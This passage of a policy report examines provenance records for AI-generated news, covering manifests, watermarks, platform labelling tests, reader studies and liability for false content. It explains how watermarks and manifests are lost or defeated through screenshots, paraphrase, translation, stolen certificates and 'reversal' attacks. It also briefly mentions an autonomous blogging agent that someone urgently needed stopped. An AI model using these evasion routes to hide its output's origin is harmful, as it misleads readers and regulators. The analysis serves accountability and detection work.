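| South Korea | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| YouTube, TikTok, Meta (not ordinary text) | No | No | No | No | Account | No | No |
| Kindle store | No | No | No | No | Account | No | No |
| Deezer, Google Search | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

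Almost none of the rules in the table require a record of the initiator, the instructions or the reviewer, and only California requires the software version. This is partly because the company that generates an image has to write the record, and it knows its own name and software version but can't know whether an editor will later review the image. Privacy concerns explain much of the remaining gap.

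Even where a column is empty, the authorities can sometimes find the missing information. Chinese law separately requires platforms to check their users' real identities, so officials can often trace a post to a person even though the label names only companies. Readers in China can't look up that identity, and an investigator in another country may find only an email address behind the account.

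### Limits on volume and demands for named authors

Some institutions limit how much a person can submit instead of asking how much AI that person used. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before formal review, capped each submitter at two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. ArXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. In 2023, Amazon had limited publishers in its Kindle store to three new titles a day.

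A cap is easier to enforce than disclosure because the server only has to count submissions, without relying on honest declarations or an accurate detector. But it also delays productive scientists who write every word themselves, and it doesn't stop someone from submitting a single fabricated paper. Because the cap applies to each account, the total remains unlimited. In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, then a record, according to Times Higher Education. With a limit of two papers each, these must have come from at least 21,076 submitters.

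Caps therefore work only if people can't easily open more accounts, so identity matters again. arXiv's 2023 authorship policy bars listing AI tools as authors and makes the named authors responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it. The policy makes someone answerable for the work, which no label in the table does. It doesn't show what the authors checked, and it would suit a newspaper better than an anonymous critic of a government.

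For the example site, a cap of 56 articles a day could improve accuracy more than a label would, because its two editors would have time to review every article. But a regulator could not tell from the number of articles whether the editors had read them.

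## Does the record survive copying, re-uploading and tampering?

Most of the rules on AI-generated content apply when a system creates an item or a publisher releases it, but many people see only a later copy. Suppose the example site illustrates the swimming-pool story with a realistic AI-generated picture of water coming through the roof. On the site's page, the picture and the article each have a C2PA manifest, a watermark and a visible "AI" label. Copying affects each of these differently, and the effects differ between pictures and text.

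### What happens to the picture

The manifest is the most detailed of the three records and the easiest to lose. If the syndication partner resizes the picture in a program that does not support C2PA, the program may drop the manifest or leave it attached to a picture it no longer matches. A screenshot is a new file and has no manifest.

A file can lose its manifest before anyone edits it. The Decoder found that one ordinary way of saving a video from OpenAI's Sora kept the manifest and another dropped it, so someone could lose the record without ever knowing it existed.

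An image watermark consists of tiny changes to the pixels, so a detector can often still find it after compression, resizing or a screenshot. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes watermarks as more durable than manifests but less certain, because a detector will sometimes miss one or report one that isn't there. A watermark also holds very little information, often just a reference number.

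The EU code of practice, by Bontcheva and colleagues, requires signatories' combined marking methods to withstand screenshots, resizing, and even printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible. Signatories may test this against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

| What someone does with the picture | Manifest | Watermark | "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republishes the original file | Intact, if the publishing software keeps it | Intact | Survives if it is part of the picture, but not if it is in the caption |
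| Resizes it with C2PA software | A new manifest links to the old one | Usually detectable | As above |
| Resizes it with other software | Missing or no longer valid | Usually detectable | As above |
| Takes a screenshot | Gone | Often detectable | Survives if it is inside the captured area |
| Uploads it to a social network | Often gone | Often detectable | Depends on the network |

### Do platforms keep and show the record?

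In October 2025, the Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that its manifest named OpenAI, and posted it to eight major social platforms with the default settings. Every platform removed the manifest (The Washington Post, *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, but viewers had to open the description to see the label, which read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

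Indicator, a publication on digital deception, ran a larger test that autumn. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

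When Indicator repeated the exercise in 2026 with more than 200 items, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

The Post's single video shows that the system failed, but not how often it fails. Indicator's figures give a better idea of the failure rate, although they depend on which tools it chose. Both posted only AI-generated items, so their results don't show how often platforms wrongly label real photographs. Neither tested articles.

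Indicator found that labelling also depended on the tool that made the item and the device that uploaded it, so a missing label is not always the platform's fault. Meta, for example, did not seem to be adding manifests to images from its own AI website, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. Some platforms read the manifest but don't disclose the information, according to Andy Parsons of Adobe, who works on the standard.

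Content from an autonomous pipeline may lack a record from the start. The Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible logo nor the manifest. A pipeline would normally use that version, since no person is there to operate the app.

The results should improve once California's ban on knowingly stripping such data starts in January 2027. The EU code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata, but it requires signatories that provide AI tools to try to keep any recognisable metadata in the material users put into them. If the partner's designer retouched the pool picture in a signatory's AI editor, the existing marking should survive.

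### Recovering a lost manifest

A watermark can lead back to a manifest that a platform has removed. For the pool picture, it would work like this:

1. The company that runs the image generator gives the picture a number, puts the number in the watermark, and stores the signed manifest under the same number.
2. A social network removes the manifest from its copy.
3. A fact-checker's software reads the number from the watermark and fetches the manifest from the store.
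4. The software computes the hash of the copy and compares it with the hash in the manifest.

If the hashes match, the fact-checker has the exact picture that the company signed. If the network also compressed the picture, the hashes won't match, and the fact-checker knows only that the copy probably comes from a picture on record. A screenshot's hash won't match either.

Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of these depended on either a valid manifest in the file or a watermark that led to a stored manifest with a matching hash. The analysis assumed that the generator had created and signed the item in a secure online environment.

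The study suggests that public checking tools show only high-confidence results and leave the rest to investigators. This would protect readers from misleading matches. But a councillor who submitted a screenshot of the pool picture might get no answer even though the software had detected the watermark. A result such as "probably derived from an AI-generated picture" would help her more, as long as the tool clearly distinguished it from a confirmed match.

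A perceptual fingerprint, or soft hash, can help when both the manifest and the watermark are missing. Unlike the hash in a manifest, it usually stays the same after small edits, because software computes it from a simplified version of the picture. The company then looks for a match in its database. But two different pictures can share a fingerprint, and a small edit that changes a picture's meaning may not change its fingerprint. Young and colleagues therefore want a person to check each match, and they do not think fingerprinting can provide high confidence. They also warn that large databases are expensive.

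All of this depends on someone keeping the manifest store running. If a checker can read the watermark but the manifest is missing, the study usually classes the result as indeterminate. The image company would keep the pool picture's original manifest, but the example site would have to keep the manifests for its own articles and edits. If the site went bankrupt and switched off its servers, nobody could retrieve those manifests. A transparency service that held only their hashes could not restore them.

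Nobody has settled who should run these stores. Young and colleagues suggest research into a central collection or a decentralised system. The EU code requires a signatory that retires its detector to provide a replacement that can still read the old markings. A signatory that closes down without providing one must give its detector to the market surveillance authorities. Officials could then read the number in an old watermark, but this would not help if the matching manifest had disappeared. The example site could reduce this risk by depositing copies of its manifests with a library or another archive.

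### False signals of authenticity

An accurate record can still mislead people. Suppose the pool's roof really leaks and a resident photographs it. Someone who wants to discredit the photograph makes a trivial change to it with an AI tool, and the tool correctly records that AI modified the picture. If a platform then displays only "AI", readers may conclude that the leak is fake. Young and colleagues call this a "reversal" attack. They recommend showing the original picture and the edited area so readers can see how little changed.

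In one of the study's hypothetical cases, an attacker does the reverse and signs an AI-generated picture as a camera photograph, using a certificate stolen from someone's device. If the owner has reported the theft, a checker with an up-to-date trust list will reject the picture. Otherwise, it may pass as a real photograph.

A valid signature can protect a false statement even when no one has stolen the signing key. In September 2025, a photographer found a fault that let Nikon's Z6III camera sign a picture it had not captured. Nikon suspended its authenticity service for the camera and revoked the certificates it had issued. Revocation limits further damage, but it can also cast doubt on genuine photographs that other owners signed under the same system.

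The security of a signature depends partly on where the signing happens. The owner of an ordinary computer can alter the software that writes the manifest, while a data centre has many layers of protection. According to Young and colleagues, the most important of these is that the administrators can be trusted and want the service to work properly. That assumption may hold for a large company's image generator, but the example site administers its own publishing software and may want to overstate how much its editors reviewed.

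Since version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, a certificate can indicate how secure the signing environment is. When the Microsoft study appeared in January 2026, no guidance existed on how to show this to readers.

Microsoft helped to found C2PA, so it has an interest in the standard's success. Yet it concedes in its study that the most capable attackers, such as those working for governments, will be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Golaszewski and colleagues similarly warn against relying on C2PA for high-stakes uses. Microsoft's case for combining the three methods is more convincing for everyday copying and less sophisticated attackers.

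If an item has lost all its marks, or came from a freely downloadable model that never added any, investigators have to fall back on detectors. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on output from known generators when nobody has tried to fool them. Off-the-shelf image detectors did much worse in research they cite, with precision below 70% on difficult test sets. They add that people trust a good detector more, so its remaining errors can do more harm.

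### What happens to the article

The article has a linked manifest in its page header, a watermark in its choice of words, and a label near the headline. The watermark can survive even a screenshot, because someone can extract the text from the image and test it.

| What someone does with the article | Manifest | Watermark | "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republishes the full text elsewhere | Lost, unless the site sends it separately or embeds it in the text | Intact | Survives only if the new publisher adds it |
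| Pastes the full text into a post | Lost if only the page header linked to it | Intact | Usually lost |
| Quotes one paragraph | Lost or no longer valid | Probably too weak to detect | Usually lost |
| Rewrites half of the words | Lost or no longer valid | Weaker | Depends on the publisher |
| Translates it into French | Lost or no longer valid | Lost, though an AI translator may add its own | Depends on the publisher |

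If someone changes €40,000 to €400,000, the manifest's hash will no longer match the text, but the watermark will hardly change because almost all the words are the same. The watermark can therefore help show that a model generated most of a text, but not that the text is still accurate or complete.

### How a text watermark works

The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) sorts the available methods into five groups, including watermarking. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published an influential early watermarking scheme that shows the basic statistics, though current systems differ in detail.

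A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word. The watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the possible choices into marked and unmarked ones, then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose a marked one. A reader notices nothing, because the model could have chosen any of these words anyway. A detector with the same key can repeat the division and count the marked words.

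Suppose that half of all words count as marked by chance. A person who writes 200 words without knowing the key will use about 100 marked ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, the result is:

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

The count is 4.2 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. A human writer would reach it once or twice in 100,000 passages. That is strong evidence, but a service using this threshold would wrongly flag 10 to 20 of every million human-written passages.

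The signal weakens quickly when the text is short or someone has edited it:

| Text | Words | Marked words | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 200 | 130 | 100 | 4.2 |
| Short extract with the same share of marked words | 40 | 26 | 20 | 1.9 |
| Original passage with half of the words replaced | 200 | 115 | 100 | 2.1 |
| French translation | 200 | About 100 | 100 | About 0 |

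The short extract has the same proportion of marked words as the original, 65%, but about one in 25 human-written extracts of that length would have at least as many by chance. In the edited passage, about 65 of the 100 remaining words are marked, as are about 50 of the 100 new ones. The real loss could be greater, because the key and the preceding words together determine which words count as marked, so replacing one word can change whether the next ones do. Translation replaces every word, and the French words have no connection with the choices the model made in English.

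At the same rate, the full 500-word story would score 6.7, and a 50-word post promoting it would score only 2.1. This helps explain why the EU code exempts very short texts.

Factual writing is harder to mark than these figures suggest, because many of its words have no good alternative. The model can choose between "strong" and "solid", but it can't replace the name of a councillor or the cost of a roof. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives an example paragraph of 55 words, only eight of which are likely places for a substitute. Seven of the eight match the key in the watermarked version, compared with four in ordinary text. If each match were a coin toss, an unmarked paragraph would reach seven or more about 3.5% of the time. A detector would therefore need many such paragraphs, and a council report full of names, dates and sums might not provide enough.

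### Which models mark their text?

By late 2026, watermarks had moved from research into the main commercial models. Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every. *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Anthropic marks text worldwide from Claude models released on or after 2 August 2026, with older models to follow during the AI Act's transition period. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that the system builds on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text and adds no hidden characters.

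OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and that developers who use its programming interface could opt in (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). A publishing pipeline would normally use this interface, so its articles could lack a watermark unless the operator asked for one. Google's interface does add a watermark, but this was not obvious. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the person who replied gave the wrong answer, then corrected it after checking with the team.

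According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*, Anthropic says its watermark survives copying and some editing but may fail on short or factual passages. OpenAI found in tests that editing can weaken its watermark, and *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, also from OpenAI, describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. Young and colleagues consider all text watermarks vulnerable to paraphrasing. Under the EU code, markings should withstand typical changes, including paraphrasing and translation into another language and back, but only "to the extent technically feasible", a qualification that will matter a great deal for text.

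Most readers can't test any of this. Stellman reported in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (November 2026) that AI companies tightly controlled their detectors and keys. OpenAI is giving researchers access first. One reason to limit access is that unrestricted use of a detector can help an attacker learn how to defeat or imitate the watermark.

Even a correct detection does not show who wrote a text. If a journalist writes an article and asks Claude to correct the grammar, the corrected version may contain the watermark, although the AI Act exempts that kind of help from marking. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, contrasts this with an article that AI wrote entirely, which a publisher can release without a label after human review. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, also warns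 that the watermark can appear on edited human writing. A watermark in an unlabelled article would therefore give an authority a reason to ask for the publisher's records, but it would not prove a breach.

### Matching text against stored outputs

The watermark in the 2023 scheme shows only whether a particular key's pattern is present. It doesn't contain an article's number, so unlike a picture's watermark, it can't be used to find a stored manifest. But people can search for the text itself. *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions*, a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes letting readers select a passage on a platform and see exact matches from elsewhere on the web with at most one click. Someone who found an unlabelled copy of the swimming-pool story could then reach the original page,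 with its label and manifest.

This part of the proposal needs no cooperation from whoever copied the text, and existing search engines could do most of the searching. It is "fuzzy" because a match shows where else the words appear, but not necessarily where they came from. Even light editing could prevent an exact match for a long passage, though a shorter passage might still match.

The memo also offers a more controversial option, in which AI companies would let search engines index the outputs of their free models. Each conversation would have its own web address and date, and a match would appear at the top of the results under a label such as "ChatGPT Record". The companies would publish only the model's answers, after removing personal information. The memo estimates that ChatGPT's free users would generate billions of conversations a year, and describes this volume as manageable for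 search engines.

The privacy risk would be high. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that someone might be able to infer a user's identity or questions from the answers alone. It suggests removing precise locations, showing answers in random order, and letting people request removal. Asking for consent would be fairer but would leave large gaps in the records. The optional logs in the EU code pose less risk, since the AI company keeps the outputs private.

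A match could also identify the wrong author. If a journalist asked a chatbot to fix the spelling in her own article, the stored answer would contain almost the whole article. A publication date earlier than the chatbot's answer would help show that she wrote it, but most people check their spelling before they publish.

The proposal's main limitation for autonomous publishing is that it covers only free models. The example site pays for access to its language model, so none of its 400 daily articles would appear in the index. Including paying customers would also reveal the site's blocked drafts and confidential work by companies that never intended to publish anything.

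## Which parts of the record should the public see?

An index of chatbot answers could expose private conversations, and publishing an operator's full event log would carry similar risks. A label that says only "AI" exposes very little, but it would hardly help the councillor check the swimming-pool story. How much to publish between these extremes depends partly on how readers use the information, which several experiments have tested.

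### What a label does to belief and sharing

A plain "AI-generated" label makes people slightly less likely to believe a misleading image and barely changes whether they would share it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image. In the first experiment, the plain label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a person of average belief from the 50th to about the 44th percentile of the unlabelled group. A label that called the image "manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations. The plain label reduced intended sharing by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, too little to rule out chance.

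Those experiments used only misleading images, so they could not show how a label affects ordinary news. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave a news article about universal basic income to a random sample of 3,861 British adults. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It had no measurable effect on support for the policy.

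A label may not make an argument less persuasive either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies. The arguments shifted people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between people who saw an AI label and those who saw no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Unlike in the British survey, the label had no significant effect on perceived accuracy. The wording may explain some of the difference between the two studies, because the American label credited an "expert AI model".

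Both surveys took place in mid-2024, when many people knew little about generative AI. Half of the British participants first read a short, neutral introduction to it, and the label's effect on perceived accuracy was 0.16 points smaller among them. This implies that the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points without the introduction and 0.08 with it. The effect may therefore have shrunk as people have become used to AI.

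Less detail is available on the EU icon. Bontcheva and colleagues report that the user tests covered noticeability, understanding, trust and how authentic the content seemed, and that people noticed all the designs easily. Their summary gives no sample size or effect sizes, but they say the findings and methods will be made public.

### Unlabelled items can gain credibility

Labels on some items can change how people judge the others. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), 1,354 people in the EU and the United States judged 24 posts as true or false. The posts paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels, and a third saw some wrong labels.

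Labeling AI images slightly raised the share of accompanying false claims that people rejected, from 82.1% to 84.9%. However, people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels. They seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true. Even so, about three-quarters wanted such labels on real platforms.

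Earlier research on warnings for disputed content found a similar "implied truth effect", in which items without a warning gain credibility. The effect persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), so a page explaining the label may not be enough to prevent it. However, an earlier study of AI labels on headlines found no such spillover, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

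The example site would create this kind of mixture if its editors reviewed 56 articles a day and it labelled the other 344. Readers might trust the 56 more than the review justified. They might also trust unlabelled articles on other sites that had broken the rules. According to Kovalchuk, Anthropic warns that a missing watermark is also weak evidence of human authorship.

### Origin and accuracy

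A label shows how an item was made, so an accurate label can appear on a false story. The swimming-pool story would carry the same label if it gave the cost as €400,000 instead of the correct €40,000. Bontcheva and colleagues state that the EU label is not meant to inform people about "the trustworthiness of the content".

Still, readers have reason to consider whether an article is AI-generated, since Russell and colleagues found hallucinated claims far more often in AI-generated newspaper articles than in human-written ones. But error rates differ between pipelines, and readers can't judge from the label how careful a site is.

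To judge accuracy, readers need the parts of the record that lead to evidence, such as a link to a committee report and a history of corrections. These may also help the publisher keep readers' trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people trusted articles less when they were labelled as AI-generated, but a list of sources reduced the effect.

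### Does it help to mention human review?

*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) notes in a review of earlier research that some readers distrust AI-labelled headlines because they assume no person was involved. A small laboratory experiment by Prajod and colleagues gives reason to doubt that telling these readers about an editor's review would restore some trust. The researchers recruited 40 people and analysed the answers of 34. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. Then one group read articles with a one-line notice about AI, while the other read articles with a paragraph that listed what the AI had done, stated that a person had reviewed the text, and gave an address for reporting errors.

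| Result | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in lifestyle articles (maximum 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Trust in political articles (maximum 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Willing to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The drop in trust for lifestyle articles was statistically significant. The overall drop in subscriptions narrowly missed significance, but the drop for articles that AI had largely written was significant. The paragraph that mentioned an editor also said much more about the AI, so these results don't show that mentioning an editor reduces trust. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to compare two notices that differed only in the sentence about review. The order may also have affected the results, since the articles without a disclosure always came first.

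Despite these results, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed notice. Of the 11 who preferred one line, eight suggested a short notice that readers could open for more detail. Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, uses the same experiment to argue for this design and warns that people may scroll past long notices. Even in the laboratory, the researchers excluded six people who had missed or skipped a notice they had been told to read.

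### What honesty can cost a publisher

The broadest evidence that disclosing AI use reduces trust comes from Schilke and Reimann, who ran 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that people placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI, mainly because using it seemed less legitimate, and that this held even for people who already suspected AI use. According to LeeYouk, trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

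The penalty doesn't appear everywhere. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read a very short story labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or with no author line. The labels had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, though people thought the stories labelled as human-written had taken far longer to write. Readers may care less about authorship in fiction because there are no facts to get wrong.

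Any penalty for disclosure falls on publishers who tell the truth. If the example site labels 344 articles and a rival falsely claims that editors reviewed all of its articles, the rival keeps its readers' trust unless someone catches it. This gives the site a reason to hire more editors, as the EU exception is meant to encourage, but also a reason to exaggerate what its two editors do. Such incentives could help explain why Russell and colleagues found so few disclosures in American newspapers, although some editors may not have known that their reporters used AI.

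The way a publisher discloses AI use may reduce the negative reaction to it. *How to Disclose?* (2026) reports a crowdfunding experiment in which people were more willing to pledge money when a disclosure of AI use seemed authentic. But a dishonest site can learn to sound authentic. LeeYouk also cites a finding that readers responded better when a news organisation said it had used an AI-generated image to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had done so to save money. The example site uses AI mainly to save money, so its honest explanation is the one readers like less.

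### Reasons to withhold parts of the record

An editor might paste a resident's complaint, including her address and medical history, into a prompt. C2PA advises software makers to obtain consent from the prompt's author, but here the author is the editor, whose consent would not protect the resident.

The review record could expose a confidential source without naming them. Suppose the council's clerk confirmed the cost of the roof on condition of anonymity. If the record showed that the editor had confirmed the figure by telephone at 08:40, the council could look for calls made at that time.

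The site's prompts may be trade secrets that took months to refine, and a competitor could copy them in minutes if they were public. LeeYouk interviewed two creators and four social media users. One creator regarded prompts as proprietary creative work, one user feared that others would misuse them, and another valued them as a record of intent.

If the site published the rule that decides which articles its editors see, somebody could word a document to avoid their review. Publishing exact details of the site's tools and accounts would also help an attacker.

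**Anonymous speech.** A council employee who runs a blogging agent that criticises the mayor could lose her job if the public could see her name in the record. A rule that hid her name could also protect someone like the operator of MJ Rathbun, and nobody can tell from an account name which kind of operator is behind it.

### Ways to disclose part of a record

An operator can withhold text and still prove later what it said. The example site could publish the hash of its prompt and show the prompt itself only to a court. A hash alone doesn't hide information that people can guess. With only two editors, anyone could hash both names and see which one matched the reviewer field. The site can prevent this by adding a long random number to the name before hashing it and revealing the number only to someone entitled to check.

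Redaction suits records that are mostly harmless. The site could remove the resident's details, note the removal visibly, and leave the rest of the prompt readable. It has to do this before publication, because people may already have copied the unredacted manifest if it waits. When a file has to contain sensitive details, Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to store them separately from the statement that AI made the content, so that software could delete the details without losing that statement.

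The site could also create a sealed record by encrypting the full file for an article and depositing it with an independent custodian, which would release it only on a court's order. This would prevent the site from quietly destroying or rewriting the deposited file after a complaint. But the custodian would become an attractive target for hackers, and somebody would have to pay it.

For anonymous speakers, an identity service could check a person's name and issue a pseudonym. Readers could then see, for example, that the same operator ran three blogs, but only a court could order the service to reveal the operator's name. The protection would therefore depend on the courts, and some American courts already set conditions for such orders. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required a company seeking the names of its anonymous online critics to try to notify them, identify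 the exact statements at issue and produce evidence for its claim. A judge would then weigh the company's need for the names against the critics' right to speak anonymously.

Keeping records for less time reduces the harm from any leak. Besides its deletion rule for logged outputs, the EU code requires providers to control access to the logs and to respect the protection of journalists' sources. Providers must also delete text uploaded to their detectors immediately after testing it. These safeguards apply to AI companies, so the example site would need its own rules for its prompts and review records.

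### Four levels of access for the 400-article site

The EU code encourages providers to consider tiered access to detailed detection results, so that the details don't confuse the general public. The example site could apply the same idea to its whole record. The scheme below has four groups, ordered from least access to most: reader, platform, researcher, and regulator or court. Each row gives the first group with access, and every later group has access too.

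| Field | First group with access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI authorship, and whether a person reviewed the text | Reader | Affects how carefully to check the article |
| Publisher's name and contact details | Reader | Gives the councillor somewhere to complain |
| Link to the council report, with its download time and hash | Reader | Lets anyone check the €40,000 |
| Article's identifier, hashes, publication time and corrections | Reader | Helps people with old copies find the right figure |
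| Model's provider, name and version | Reader, after a click | Reveals little, but most people won't need it |
| Reviewer's role and decision | Reader, after a click | Shows who approved the text without exposing an individual |
| Type and time of the trigger, and the software account | Platform | Helps to link accounts that belong to one network |
| Partners that received a copy | Platform | Helps corrections reach copies without publishing a customer list |
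| Model settings, prompts and editorial rules, with the dates of changes | Researcher | Allows tests of whether they cause errors, under a duty of confidentiality |
| Notes, tool calls, automated checks and blocked drafts, without personal data | Researcher | Shows how often the software fails |
| Review times, changes and hashes of reviewed versions, without names | Researcher | Shows whether editors had enough time |
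| Names of the reviewer, the person who authorised the schedule and whoever last changed the prompt | Regulator or court | Needed to question someone, but could expose staff to harassment |
| Full prompts, notes and blocked drafts | Regulator or court | May contain personal data or false accusations |
| Reviewer's description of the checks | Regulator or court, without confidential sources | Needed to test a claim of review |

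A reader of the swimming-pool story would see one line, such as "Written by AI from a council report; not reviewed by an editor", with a link to the report and a button for more. Platforms would get their fields in machine-readable form. The site should keep the identities of confidential sources out of the log, so that a regulator can't obtain them by asking for the file. A court that wanted them would then have to question the editor under the country's source-protection rules.

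The researcher level is the hardest to set up, because someone has to decide who qualifies. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from very large platforms and search engines, but the rule doesn't cover a small news site. The site could make an agreement with a university, though it might choose one unlikely to criticize it. Researchers would learn much more from several months of records than from the record of one article, since they could compare error rates before and after a prompt change.

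The site also needs a deletion schedule. It could keep the readers' fields for as long as the article is online, and the names and full prompts for two years, or longer if a complaint or court case is still open. If the event log contains only hashes of the prompts, the site can delete the text without breaking the hash chain. It should delete the random numbers at the same time, so nobody can test guesses against the remaining hashes. A shorter period would protect staff and residents better, but it would also help an operator that wanted to delete evidence before anyone complained.

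### Who would object?

The Swedish and Norwegian journalists' unions, which opposed even basic records of individual reviews, would probably object most to the regulator's access. The site could require a regulator to name an article and explain its request, and could let a judge settle disputes. These rules would prevent routine inspection in a country with independent courts, but not where the government controls both the regulator and the judges.

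Anonymous bloggers in such a country would have an even stronger objection, since any file that links a pseudonym to a name can leak. They would be safest if no such file existed. An exemption for unpaid individuals would protect many of them, but it would also leave future agents like MJ Rathbun untraceable.

People in Shambaugh's position could object that a court order takes too long and costs too much. He needed someone to stop the agent within hours, which did not require knowing the operator's name. An identity service that forwarded urgent complaints without revealing the operator would have partly met that need, if the operator read them.

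Advocates of openness might say that the scheme gives institutions most of the evidence and the public the least. Three participants in the experiment by Prajod and colleagues did ask for more details, such as the model used and AI's share of each step. The site could voluntarily publish more fields, as long as they contained no personal data or confidential sources.

Small publishers would object to the work of redacting records. If each article's record took 15 minutes to redact, a researcher's request for 100 records would take 25 hours. At a site with two editors, that much of their combined time could have gone to reviewing 100 articles.

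## Who is answerable when the record is missing or false?

Suppose the example site publishes an article falsely stating that a local roofer who bid for the swimming-pool job has a fraud conviction. The pipeline confused her with someone with the same name in an old news report. The syndication partner copies the article at nine, and by noon a customer has cancelled a contract with her. When she complains, the company points to a log entry, "Human review: approved", although nobody had opened the article before it was published.

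### Five possible defendants

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. Each EU country has its own version, so the roofer's rights would depend on where she sued, but the possible defendants would be much the same in all of them.

The news company is the easiest to sue because it is both operator and publisher. Where two businesses share those roles, as at Daily News, the editor could argue that the software company's system invented the conviction, and the software company could reply that the editor was free to stop the article. The roofer could usually sue both, and a log of who controlled the instructions would help a court divide the damages between them.

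Someone who repeats a defamatory statement is normally liable for it too, so the syndication partner is also at risk. German law lets publishers rely on recognised news agencies without checking every story, and some American states have a similar "wire service" defence. An automated site might not count as such a source, especially if its articles carry the notice "not reviewed by an editor". Because an honest label weakens the partner's defence, the partner might start checking the articles or switch to a supplier that labels less.

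The model provider is harder to hold liable, because a customer decided to publish the model's output. The host's liability depends heavily on whether the roofer sues in Europe or the United States.

| Party | Record the roofer would want from it | Record it would want for its own defence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sources, automated checks and the true review history | Proof of a real check and a prompt correction |
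| Publisher, if separate | Who could approve or stop the article | The contract that gave the operator control |
| Syndication partner | When it took the copy, and any label or correction it received | Why it trusted the site, and when it removed the copy |
| Model provider | The request and answer behind the article, and earlier complaints about similar errors | Proof that the accusation was already in the customer's input |
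| Host | The customer's identity, and when her complaint arrived | When it removed the article |

The false log entry would probably hurt the company more than a correct entry of "none". If the editor's account shows no login that morning, the roofer's lawyer can ask the judge to distrust the whole log, including accurate entries that help the company.

### Lawsuits over AI output

*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, counted nine US claims over defamatory AI output by June 2026. The cases below all concern companies that show their own model's answers to the public. Each company is provider, operator and publisher at once, so the rulings are a better guide to the news company's position than to its model supplier's.

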